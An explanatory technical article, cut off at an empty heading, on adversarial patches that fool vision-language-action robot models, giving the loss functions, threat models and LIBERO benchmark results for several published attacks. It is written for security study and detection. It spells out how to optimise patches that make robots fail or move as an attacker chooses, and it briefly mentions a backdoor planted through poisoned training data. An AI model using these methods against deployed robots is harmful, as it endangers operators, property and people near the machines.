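# Adversarial patches against robot vision, and detecting them at run time

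## How a robot sees, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a printed image or textured object, computed to make a camera-guided model misinterpret the scene while the patch is in view. The first patches, in 2017, caused programs that name the main object in a photograph to give the wrong name. Researchers have since aimed patches at robots, especially those that run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. A patch that works on a VLA makes the robot's arm move the wrong way, so anyone who wants to prevent harm has to detect the patch while the robot is running.

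### From camera frame to movement

Most VLAs start as vision-language models (VLMs), which give text answers to questions about pictures. Developers then retrain them on recordings of robots at work. Patch researchers often test OpenVLA, whose weights anyone can download. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that the model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot episodes.

OpenVLA takes one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the square's content. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, the vision transformer, for labelling photographs. It multiplies the pixels of each square by a learned matrix, adds a second vector that marks the square's position, and passes the results through a stack of attention layers.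 OpenVLA runs two such encoders side by side. SigLIP supplies information about what things are, and DINOv2 supplies finer spatial detail. Each encoder produces 256 vectors, one per square (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), so the squares form a 16 by 16 grid and each is 14 pixels wide. OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each square end to end to form that square's visual token.

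A small network called the projector converts the visual tokens into the format that the language model, Llama 2, accepts. The language model processes them together with the words of the instruction and generates an action. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole pipeline as one line:

$$\mathbf{y} = f_{\text{act}}\big(f_{\text{llm}}([\,f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(\mathbf{x})),\ \text{tok}(c)\,])\big)$$

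From the inside out, $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $f_{\text{v}}$ the encoder, $f_{\text{prj}}$ the projector, $\text{tok}(c)$ the instruction split into tokens, $f_{\text{llm}}$ the language model and $f_{\text{act}}$ the part that turns its output into the movement $\mathbf{y}$. A patch changes only $\mathbf{x}$, so every later stage runs as designed but on bad input.

Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. For each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

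$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The formula does not favour neighbouring squares, so a square in one corner of the image can affect a square in the opposite corner from the first layer onwards. The softmax also exponentiates the scores, so a token with a moderately higher score than the others can get nearly all the weight. If 256 tokens all have the same score, each gets a weight of 0.4 per cent. If the score of one token then rises by 8, its weight rises to 92 per cent.

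Whoever controls the pixels of a square can therefore influence every other token. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, worked out when this influence is strongest. In trained transformers, the queries and keys can form separate, distant clusters. Moving a single key towards the queries then makes it the best match for most of them. With patches that covered 0.5 per cent of the image, they reduced a vision transformer's accuracy to as low as zero. This is a worst case, since they had full access to the model and fixed the patch's position in advance. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) had also traced the weakness to attention, reporting that the attention weight on the attacked square came close to 1.

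VLAs differ in how they produce the final movement. An OpenVLA action is seven numbers: three for the change in position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Each bin replaced one of the least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so the model picks a movement the way it would pick the next word. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that each bin is only about 0.007 wide. An attack that only shifts the model's choice to the neighbouring bin therefore hardly changes the arm's movement. OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. It bases each one on a single image, with no history,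 as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes.

The $\pi_0$ family, from the company Physical Intelligence, outputs continuous numbers in chunks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, describe a model that takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns the next 50 actions together. It generates them by flow matching. A separate set of weights, the action expert, starts from random noise $\mathbf{A}^0$ and moves it towards a plausible action sequence in ten small steps:

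$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau+\delta} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \delta\, \mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

The observation $\mathbf{o}$ contains the images, instruction and joint angles, and $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ is the velocity the network learns to output. To train the network, the developers blend a demonstrated chunk of actions $\mathbf{A}$ with noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ and teach it to output $\mathbf{A} - \boldsymbol\epsilon$, which points straight from the noise to the demonstration. At 50 actions per second, a chunk covers one second of movement.

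Later models in the family keep this scheme. *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes $\pi_{0.5}$ as a SigLIP encoder, a projector, the Gemma language model and an action expert, and uses chunks of 32 actions. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) enlarges the language model and the action expert and also trains the model to predict action tokens, but the robot still executes chunks generated by flow matching. The split does not follow model names exactly, because *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* presents a variant of OpenVLA, called OFT, that takes images from several cameras and outputs continuous chunks.

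$\pi_0$ receives proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own joint positions, whereas the original OpenVLA does not and has to locate the robot's arm in the image. This difference is directly relevant to defence.

Both kinds of model work in a closed loop. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) writes this as $s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$, meaning that the next state of the world depends on the current state and the action just taken. A wrong movement changes what the camera sees next, and the next action starts from the resulting state. Small errors can build up until the gripper closes on empty air, so the error on a single frame is a poor guide to the harm a patch does.

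### The patch

Let $x$ be the clean image, $p$ the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The image that reaches the model is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the scene stays as it was. Inside, the patch replaces it completely, and its pixels may take any value that an image can hold. Experimenters usually rotate, shear and shift $p$ at random before pasting it, as a stand-in for changes of viewpoint.

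*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch that fills 5 per cent of the image. At OpenVLA's resolution, a square patch of that area is about 50 pixels wide and, if upright, touches between 16 and 25 of the 256 squares. To make a patch, the attacker picks a quantity to maximise, such as the gap between the model's actions on the clean and patched images, and repeatedly adjusts the patch's pixels to increase it. Maximising the average of that quantity over many images gives a universal patch, meant to work across many scenes, tasks and moments.

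In earlier adversarial images, by contrast, the attacker could alter every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A person sees no difference. This faint noise is made for one particular digital image, and to add it to what a robot sees, the attacker generally needs access to the data stream between camera and model. A patch is plainly visible, but anyone who can reach the table can put it there. Because the patch is visible and confined to one region, a detector can also look for it.

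*Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced the idea. Brown, Mané and colleagues optimised a round sticker to make image classifiers output the label "toaster", printed it on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. The classifier had identified the banana with 97 per cent confidence, but with the sticker there it identified a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. They reasoned that a classifier has to give one label to a picture of several things, so it learns to find the most salient item, and the sticker was more salient than any real object. The patch had some effect on a third-party phone app that they had not trained on, but only when it filled a large part of the frame.

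An adversarial patch can stop a transformer from finding other objects in the scene, although Brown and colleagues expected such a patch not to affect the rest of the image when the model's job was to find every object. Lovisotto and colleagues used patches to cut the average precision of DETR, an object detector built on attention, to under 3 per cent. VLAs have attention in both the encoder and the language model, so there is good reason to expect damage well beyond the squares that the patch covers.

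### What the attacker knows and controls

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) assumes that the attacker can place one patch in the robot's field of view but cannot change the model's parameters, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. Most patch research makes similar assumptions. The hard part for the attacker is computing the patch beforehand, and studies differ considerably in what they assume the attacker knows when doing this.

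A white-box attacker has the parameters and gradients of the model that runs the robot. Wang and colleagues work in this setting, which fits a robot that runs on downloaded weights. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* calls its attacker grey-box. This attacker can query the model and has the internal information needed to optimise a patch, but cannot alter the model or the controller.

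Black-box attackers cannot see the target's parameters or gradients. *Hidden in Plain Sight* includes one who submits images and instructions and sees only the actions the target returns. Others never query the target and rely on transfer, which means a patch made on one model or task also works on another. Lu and colleagues optimise a patch on a single substitute VLA and test it on different ones. The attacker in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) has a public VLA and data from various tasks, but does not know which task the victim robot will perform. Pang and colleagues assume the least, giving their attacker only the public VLM from which the developers built the VLA and a public set of images and instructions that resemble the robot's tasks.

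White-box results are best treated as an upper bound on what a patch can do, while transfer results are closer to what an outsider could achieve against a proprietary robot. In either setting, the attacker may also know about the detector, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive.

### LIBERO and the measures

Much of the evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and security had no part in the design. Patch researchers use four suites of ten tasks:

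- **Spatial**: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
- **Object**: each task asks the robot to pick up and place a different object.
- **Goal**: the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- **Long**: ten tasks with many steps, which the benchmark's authors drew from a larger set of 100.

The simulator ends an attempt and counts it as a success when a list of conditions holds, for example that the bowl is on the plate. Conditions like this describe where objects end up, so an arm that hits something on the way can still succeed.

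The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes its task. Pang and colleagues run 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite, which leaves a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way on a rate near one half. They also test control patches that are not optimised, and these lower the success rate by much more than the sampling error. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.75 per cent of clean attempts, averaged over the four suites. A plain grey square at a random position lowered this to 48.15 per cent, and a patch of random noise had about the same effect. UniVLA, a VLA built on the same VLM, fell from 93.08 to 67.55 per cent with the noise patch. So if an attack lowers OpenVLA's success rate by 25 points, most of the drop may come from covering part of the picture, and a study that omits such a control overstates what the optimisation achieved.

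Detectors need other measures, such as recall and the false positive rate. A detector gives each frame a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Suppose four attacked frames score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean frames score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four attacked frames raise an alarm, so recall is 75 per cent. One of the five clean frames also raises an alarm, so the false positive rate is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50 per cent.

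AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random attacked frame scores above a random clean one. In the example, the attacked frame scores higher in 17 of the 20 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm, because a robot has to run at one threshold, usually one that gives very few false positives.

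Most published results come from simulation and from models with open weights. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on AI-driven robots and related systems up to August 2026. Half involved cameras or other sensors, and a large share of the work relied mainly on simulation. Attacks can be much less effective on real robots than in simulation. Wang and colleagues report that their patches raised failure rates by up to 100 per cent in simulation and by 43 per cent on a real robot.

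The survey cautions that its counts measure research attention rather than how often attacks happen, for which there is little evidence. A search of news coverage in late 2026 found research demonstrations but no case of anyone using a patch maliciously against a working robot. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one demonstration in which black-and-white stripes could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle. The search did not cover incident databases, and an operator whose robot dropped a part because of a patch might never learn the cause.

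## Patches optimised to change the robot's actions

An attacker with access to a VLA's output can optimise a patch directly to change the robot's movement. The loss, which is the quantity being optimised, is computed from the actions the model returns. Wang and colleagues designed three such losses for OpenVLA, and later studies often use them as baselines.

### Why one wrong bin hardly matters

The usual way to attack a classifier is to lower the probability of the correct answer. Since OpenVLA picks its actions from bins, this method applies to it too, and Wang and colleagues include it as a baseline called UMA (untargeted manipulation attack):

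$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UMA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(F(x+\delta),\, y_{gt})\big]$$

Here $F(x+\delta)$ is the model's output for an image with the patch $\delta$ in it, and $y_{gt}$ is the correct bin. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that bin. Minimising the loss drives this probability towards zero, but the loss is the same whichever wrong bin replaces the correct one, even the neighbouring bin, only about 0.007 away.

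Errors of a few bins can still make a robot fail if they always point the same way. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) disturbed the actions of several VLAs on LIBERO. With a constant offset of 0.03 on every number, roughly four bins, OpenVLA succeeded in only 11.8 per cent of attempts. With random noise of up to 0.04 in either direction, it succeeded in 25.4 per cent. For $\pi_0$ the two figures were 23.0 and 63.5 per cent. Random errors partly cancel from one step to the next, whereas a steady offset carries the arm further off course. An attacker who wants to be confident of causing a failure therefore needs to push the action a long way or keep pushing it in a consistent direction.

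### Three losses on the action

The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes each number as far as it can go. For each of the seven numbers, or degrees of freedom, the attacker looks up the correct value and finds which end of the allowed range is farther away. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.2, the far end is −1. That end becomes the target $y_{adv}$, and the loss is the squared distance to it:

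$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i}\big(y^i_{soft}-y^i_{adv}\big)^2, \qquad y^i_{soft}=\sum_{b=1}^{256} P^i_b\,\frac{b}{256}$$

$P^i_b$ is the probability that the model assigns to bin $b$ for number $i$, and the loss rescales the range of actions to about 0 to 1. The robot carries out only the most probable bin, and because that choice changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. The soft value $y_{soft}$ is the probability-weighted average of all bins, so it changes smoothly. Moving a little probability from a middle bin to a distant one lowers the loss immediately, while moving it to a neighbouring bin barely changes the loss.

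The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) turns the direction in which the hand moves. It uses only the three position numbers, written together as a vector $y^p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{y^p_{adv}\cdot y^p}{\|y^p_{adv}\|\,\|y^p\|}+\beta\,\frac{1}{\|y^p_{adv}-y^p\|_2}\right]$$

In this formula, $y^p_{adv}$ is the movement that the model predicts with the patch in view. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the correct and the attacked movement. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if the movement is reversed. The cosine ignores length, so the second term adds a penalty that shrinks as the two movements get farther apart. Wang and colleagues tried four pairs of weights and had the most success with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which put most of the emphasis on direction.

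The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) forces a value of the attacker's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TMA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(F(x+\delta)^I,\, y_T^I)\big]$$

$I$ is the set of numbers under attack and $y_T$ is the chosen value for each. This loss is the same cross-entropy without the minus sign, so minimising it raises the probability of the target bin. *Hidden in Plain Sight* points out that the losses also differ in the data they require. UMA, UADA and UPA require the correct action for every training image, so the attacker needs recordings of a robot doing the task properly. TMA requires only images, instructions and a target.

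### Measuring the error, and the results in simulation

A failure rate does not tell us how far a patch moves the actions. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which divides the error in each number by the largest error possible there and averages over the $|I|$ numbers under attack:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\frac{|a^i-a^i_{gt}|}{\max\big(|a^i_{gt}-a^i_{\min}|,\ |a^i_{gt}-a^i_{\max}|\big)}$$

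If the range is again −1 to 1, the correct value is 0.2 and the attacked value is −0.1, the error is 0.3. The largest possible error is 1.2, the distance from 0.2 to −1, so the NAD is 0.3 / 1.2 = 25 per cent. An error of one bin gives an NAD of less than 1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested two sets of patches in simulation. They made the first set on the Long version of OpenVLA with simulated images, and the second on the base model with BridgeData V2, a collection of about 60,000 recordings of real robots. They tested both sets on four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite. The robot attempted each task 50 times, so each figure for a suite comes from 500 attempts. Each patch filled 5 per cent of the image and stayed at a fixed spot, chosen for each suite so that it hid neither the objects nor the robot. The table gives averages over the four suites for attacks on the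 three position numbers.

| Patch | Failure rate, made on LIBERO (%) | NAD (%) | Failure rate, made on BridgeData V2 (%) | NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | – | 23.5 | – |
| Random noise | 28.3 | – | 28.3 | – |
| UMA | 99.5 | 11.4 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| UADA | 100 | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 |
| UPA | 89.7 | 14.5 | 70.7 | 26.9 |
| TMA, all three set to zero | 100 | – | 86.6 | – |

UADA made the robot fail every attempt, but UMA, the plain classifier attack, did almost as well with patches made on LIBERO. UMA's NAD of 11.4 per cent shows that it moved the actions by many bins, although its loss did not require this. The argument about neighbouring bins is therefore correct about the loss, but it did not predict how UMA would perform. UADA's advantage appears with the BridgeData patches, which had to work on images and model weights that the attacker had not used. With those patches, the robot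 still succeeded in about a fifth of attempts under UMA and in none under UADA.

A larger NAD does not always mean more failures. UPA moved the actions farther than UMA in both settings but caused fewer failures. Wang and colleagues saw erratic movement under UPA, with the hand sometimes leaving the camera's view, but a large error at a harmless moment can matter less than a small one during the grasp.

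The random-noise patch raised the failure rate by about 5 points, whereas the unoptimised patches of Pang and colleagues lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 20 points. The difference is probably due to placement, since Pang and colleagues put their patches at random positions, where they can cover the bowl or the gripper. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an ordinary-looking picture with no optimisation had an intermediate effect, raising OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent. All these controls had far less effect than the optimised patches.

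The patches had a much smaller effect on LLaRA, an unrelated VLA. Wang and colleagues pasted them into its input images on a separate benchmark with four levels of difficulty, and the best patch at each level raised the failure rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. Without a noise patch for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this increase came from the optimisation.

Some of the optimised patches closely resemble the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model trained on one robot, seen from a narrow range of camera positions, learns to rely on the arm's appearance. They also suspect that the optimisation finds a pattern the model mistakes for part of the arm.

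### Forcing a single number

Wang and colleagues also ran TMA on each of the seven numbers separately, with a target of zero. For the first six, zero means no movement along or around that axis. With the patches made on LIBERO, forcing any one of the three position numbers to zero caused failure in more than 99 per cent of attempts, while forcing the rotation about the x-axis to zero caused failure in 67.6 per cent.

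Their explanation is that this rotation is often redundant. To pick up a bowl from above, the gripper does not need to turn about the x-axis, so the correct value is already close to zero and the patch makes the robot do what it would have done anyway. The 37.4 per cent failure rate on the Object suite fits this explanation, but the 94.0 per cent rate on the Spatial suite does not fit it well, because every task there involves putting a bowl on a plate. TMA's loss does not constrain the other six numbers, so the patch may well have disturbed some of them too.

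Targets other than zero also worked, though less well. Wang and colleagues tried −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the first position number and got average failure rates between 74 and 88 per cent. The average gap between the model's prediction and the target was 0.05 to 0.07 for targets of −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.11 to 0.13 for −1 and 1. This gap is better evidence of control than the failure rate, because a robot can fail its task without making the movement the attacker wanted.

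### Attacking the first step of flow matching

Models in the $\pi_0$ family generate actions by flow matching, following a learned velocity away from random noise in ten steps, rather than by choosing from bins. Many researchers came to regard this design as robust, largely because of tests by Guo and colleagues. Across 17 kinds of disturbance, $\pi_0$'s success rate was 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's and 5.1 points higher than that of $\pi_0$-FAST, which is built on the same VLM but outputs action tokens. Guo and colleagues took the second gap as a sign that the way $\pi_0$ generates actions helps. Their disturbances included camera noise, blur, extra objects and reworded instructions, but no patches optimised against the model.

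Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that the robustness is mostly an illusion. They first adapted UADA to $\pi_0$ by maximising the squared difference between the final action chunks with and without the patch, backpropagating through all ten steps. They measure an attack by the share of normally solved tasks it breaks, so a drop in success from 80 to 40 per cent counts as 50 per cent. By this measure, UADA broke 13.2 per cent of tasks, while a patch of random pixels broke 3.7 per cent.

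Their own attack ignores the final action and maximises the change in the velocity at the first step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRIFT}}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{o}}\,\big\|\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{0},\mathbf{o}^{+})-\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{A}^{0},\mathbf{o})\big\|_2^2$$

$\mathbf{A}^0$ is the starting noise, $\mathbf{o}$ the clean observation and $\mathbf{o}^+$ the same observation with the patch. The patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the wrist-camera image, and always appears at the same place over the gripper. Tae and Lee optimised it on 696 wrist images from the Spatial suite. They tested it on all four suites, with 100 attempts per suite and three separately optimised patches. The patch made $\pi_0$ fail 99.8 per cent of the tasks it normally solves. For $\pi_{0.5}$ they needed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image, which made the model fail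 99.3 per cent.

An early error does so much damage because each step starts from the result of the one before. In one experiment, Tae and Lee showed the model the patch at a single step and used the clean image for the rest. When that step came early, the deviation in the velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold, even though every later step used the clean image. They credit the basic idea to FlowHijack, an earlier attack that plants a backdoor by retraining the model on poisoned data, whereas DRIFT doesn't change the model's weights.

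Attacking several early steps together was less effective than attacking a single step. Patches optimised against the sum of the first three velocity changes broke 77.5 per cent of tasks on average, and those optimised against the first five broke 79.7 per cent. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. Each step's gradient changes the patch's pixels differently, and the gradients for the first and last steps partly oppose each other, with a cosine of about −0.35. Two gradients of length 1 at that angle add up to a gradient of length 1.14, instead of 2 if they were aligned, so over 40 per cent of the signal cancels.

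They tested the explanation with PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. PCGrad raised the share of broken tasks from 92 to 100 per cent for three steps and from 77 to 100 per cent for five, but only from 14.9 to 30.9 per cent for all ten. Conflict between gradients clearly explains some of the weakness of longer attacks, but the ten-step result suggests that something else also contributes.

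The first step is also not the only vulnerable one. When Tae and Lee attacked one step at a time, attacking any of the first six made nearly every task fail, while attacking any of the last four made almost none fail. They chose the first because attacking it takes the least compute. An attacker targeting a later step has to compute all the steps before it, whereas DRIFT needs one pass through the velocity network per update and runs on a single consumer graphics card.

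In the five attacked runs that Tae and Lee traced in detail, the robot closed its gripper after four control steps on average, compared with about 46 in clean runs. The arm then kept moving with the gripper shut, and its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. In one task the patch also changed how attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction was spread over the wrist image. The squares under the patch received 1.7 per cent of it when the view was clean, and about 30 per cent with the patch in place.

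The average NAD for $\pi_0$ was 8.5 per cent, less than half of the 17.9 per cent that UADA produced on OpenVLA. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Tae and Lee measure the error against the action the clean model would have taken, not a recorded correct action. Even so, a detector that flags only large action errors could miss a patch that makes nearly every task fail.

DRIFT shows that flow matching alone does not protect a robot from an attacker who has the model's weights. The result is less informative about attackers without them. A 64-pixel patch made on $\pi_0$ broke only 8.9 per cent of tasks on $\pi_{0.5}$, hardly more than the 6.5 per cent for random pixels, though one made on $\pi_{0.5}$ broke 24.7 per cent on $\pi_0$. Pang and colleagues likewise found that patches made on the VLM behind the target lose nearly all their effect on flow-matching models. So far,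 flow matching does seem to make a robot harder to attack with a patch made on another model.

Losses on the final action can also work against these models. UADA broke 30.5 per cent of tasks on $\pi_{0.5}$ in Tae and Lee's tests, but the results varied widely. On the Spatial suite the average was 34.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 46.2 over three patches, which is about what one would see if one patch broke every task and the other two almost none. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) also used UADA, on a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that takes images from one fixed camera. Success on the Long suite fell from 54.4 to 26.0 per cent when the patch appeared ten times during an attempt. For SmolVLA, a smaller flow-matching model, success fell from 41.4 to 6.2 per cent.

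### Attackers who see less

All these attacks rely on images from complete runs of the robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* studies an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run that may last 220 to 520 steps. The attacker has to design one patch from those frames, and the patch stays in place for the rest of the run.

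The method first chooses a location. It takes the last frame the attacker saw, finds which squares receive the most attention from the words of the instruction, and puts a patch of 42 by 42 pixels over the 3 by 3 block with the highest total. It then optimises the patch's content with two losses. One shifts the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from where it normally falls. The other acts on the output. The attacker samples 100 possible directions of movement, fits a smooth curve through the path so far plus each continuation, and picks the direction $d_{u^\star}$ that would bend the path most sharply. The loss rewards predicted movements in that direction:

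$$\mathcal{L}_{traj} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)},\, d_{u^\star}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of frames seen, and $\hat{\text{Dir}}^{(t)}$ is the direction that the model predicts at frame $t$ with the patch present. The attacker can compute the bend from a few seconds of movement, though a sharp bend does not guarantee that the task fails.

With 30 frames, the attack succeeded in 81.0 per cent of episodes on OpenVLA, averaged over the four suites. Dropping the attention loss reduced this to 64 per cent, and dropping the trajectory loss reduced it to 67 per cent. UADA, limited to the same frames and 50 rounds of optimisation, reached 59 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues obtained 100 per cent with full data and a much longer optimisation. With ten frames, the new attack fell to 58.7 per cent and UADA to 24 per cent. The new attack was least successful on the Spatial suite,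 at 33.4 per cent with ten frames, probably because the movements there are short and the robot can correct small deviations. Forty frames were no better than thirty, since a longer wait leaves less of the run to disrupt.

These percentages are hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues. The study defines its success rate as the share of episodes that fail under attack, yet it reports 12.0 per cent for UADA on the Long suite with ten frames, even though OpenVLA fails nearly half of its attempts on that suite without an attack. So the figures presumably leave out episodes that fail anyway. The study also did not test an unoptimised patch at the chosen location. A patch over the most attended part of the image may well hide something the robot needs to see, so an unknown part of the 81 per cent may come from the patch blocking the view.

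Another obstacle is that making the patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. At OpenVLA's rate of about six actions per second, a robot attempting a task in the Spatial, Object or Goal suite would reach the step limit in that time. An attacker can pause a simulation while computing the patch, but a real attack would need a robot that repeats the same task.

Other attackers can watch the model for as long as they like but cannot see inside it. In the black-box version of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the loss is the squared distance between the action the model returns and the one the attacker wants. Without gradients, the attacker tests many random variations of the patch on the model and moves away from those with a high loss. This made OpenVLA fail 86.0 per cent of attempts in simulation. A version of TMA adapted to work from queries caused 42.3 per cent to fail, barely more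 than the 39.5 per cent for the unoptimised picture. Much of the difference is probably because *Hidden in Plain Sight* varies the compressed code of an image generator instead of individual pixels. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) also uses only the model's outputs, and optimises the texture of a sphere with a loss that combines deviation from the normal path, changes in the actions and failure of the task.

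## Patches optimised to corrupt the encoder's features

An attacker can target only the visual encoder, using a loss that measures how much the patch changes the visual tokens. This takes less computation than optimising a loss on the robot's actions, because the attacker never computes an action.

Such a patch could work on many robots, because developers build VLAs from a few public encoders. For example, both OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ use SigLIP. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that someone who attacks an open encoder can use the result against any system that relies on it. However, developers usually keep training the encoder on robot data, so two robots that started with the same encoder may end up with different encoder weights.

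If the target has a different encoder altogether, much less of a patch's effect may carry over. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) compared which fifth of an image's squares matter most to different encoders. Of all the squares in the top fifth for either SigLIP or a large CLIP model, only 16 per cent were in the top fifth for both, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. The study covers chat models and faint noise over the whole image, so the figures may differ for patches on robots.

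### EDPA

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA). It maximises a weighted sum of two losses. The first separates the attacked tokens from the clean ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau)}$$

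Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the clean token for square $i$, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ is the attacked token for the same square, computed with the patch in view, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. The loss is low when each clean token resembles its own attacked token more than any other. If it resembled all 256 equally, the loss would be $\ln 256$, about 5.5. Maximising the loss therefore breaks the match between a square's clean and attacked tokens.

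The second loss breaks the alignment between image and text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

The $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the vectors for the $M$ tokens of the instruction. Any change in similarity counts, whether an image token becomes more or less similar to the word "bowl". Xu and colleagues gave the first loss a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The attacker needs the encoder and the word vectors, but not the language model's layers or recordings of correct actions.

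The table gives failure rates for 50-by-50-pixel patches, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. OFT is the OpenVLA variant that outputs continuous chunks of actions. For the last column, Xu and colleagues made the patches on the base model from which the target was fine-tuned.

| Target | No patch (%) | Random noise (%) | EDPA, made on the target (%) | EDPA, made on the base model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
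| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 | 75.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 29.8 |
| $\pi_0$ | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 23.9 |

On OpenVLA, EDPA does at least as well as the attacks that target the action, which reached a failure rate of about 97 per cent in the same tests. It is less effective on the other two models. Both also take images from a wrist camera, so Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each view. The last column is closest to the case of a shared public encoder, and it shows that fine-tuning removes much of the effect. For $\pi_0$, the patch from the base model raised the failure rate by 9 points compared with no patch, and random noise raised it by about half as much.

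Xu and colleagues also mapped OpenVLA's attention weights from the words of the instruction to the squares of the image. With no patch, or a patch of random noise, the weights fell mostly on the robot's arm and the objects. With the EDPA patch, they shifted to the patch in both the first and last layers of the language model. Neither loss includes attention, so the shift was a by-product. It matches the attention weakness researchers found in image classifiers in 2021 and 2022.

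### UPA-RFAS

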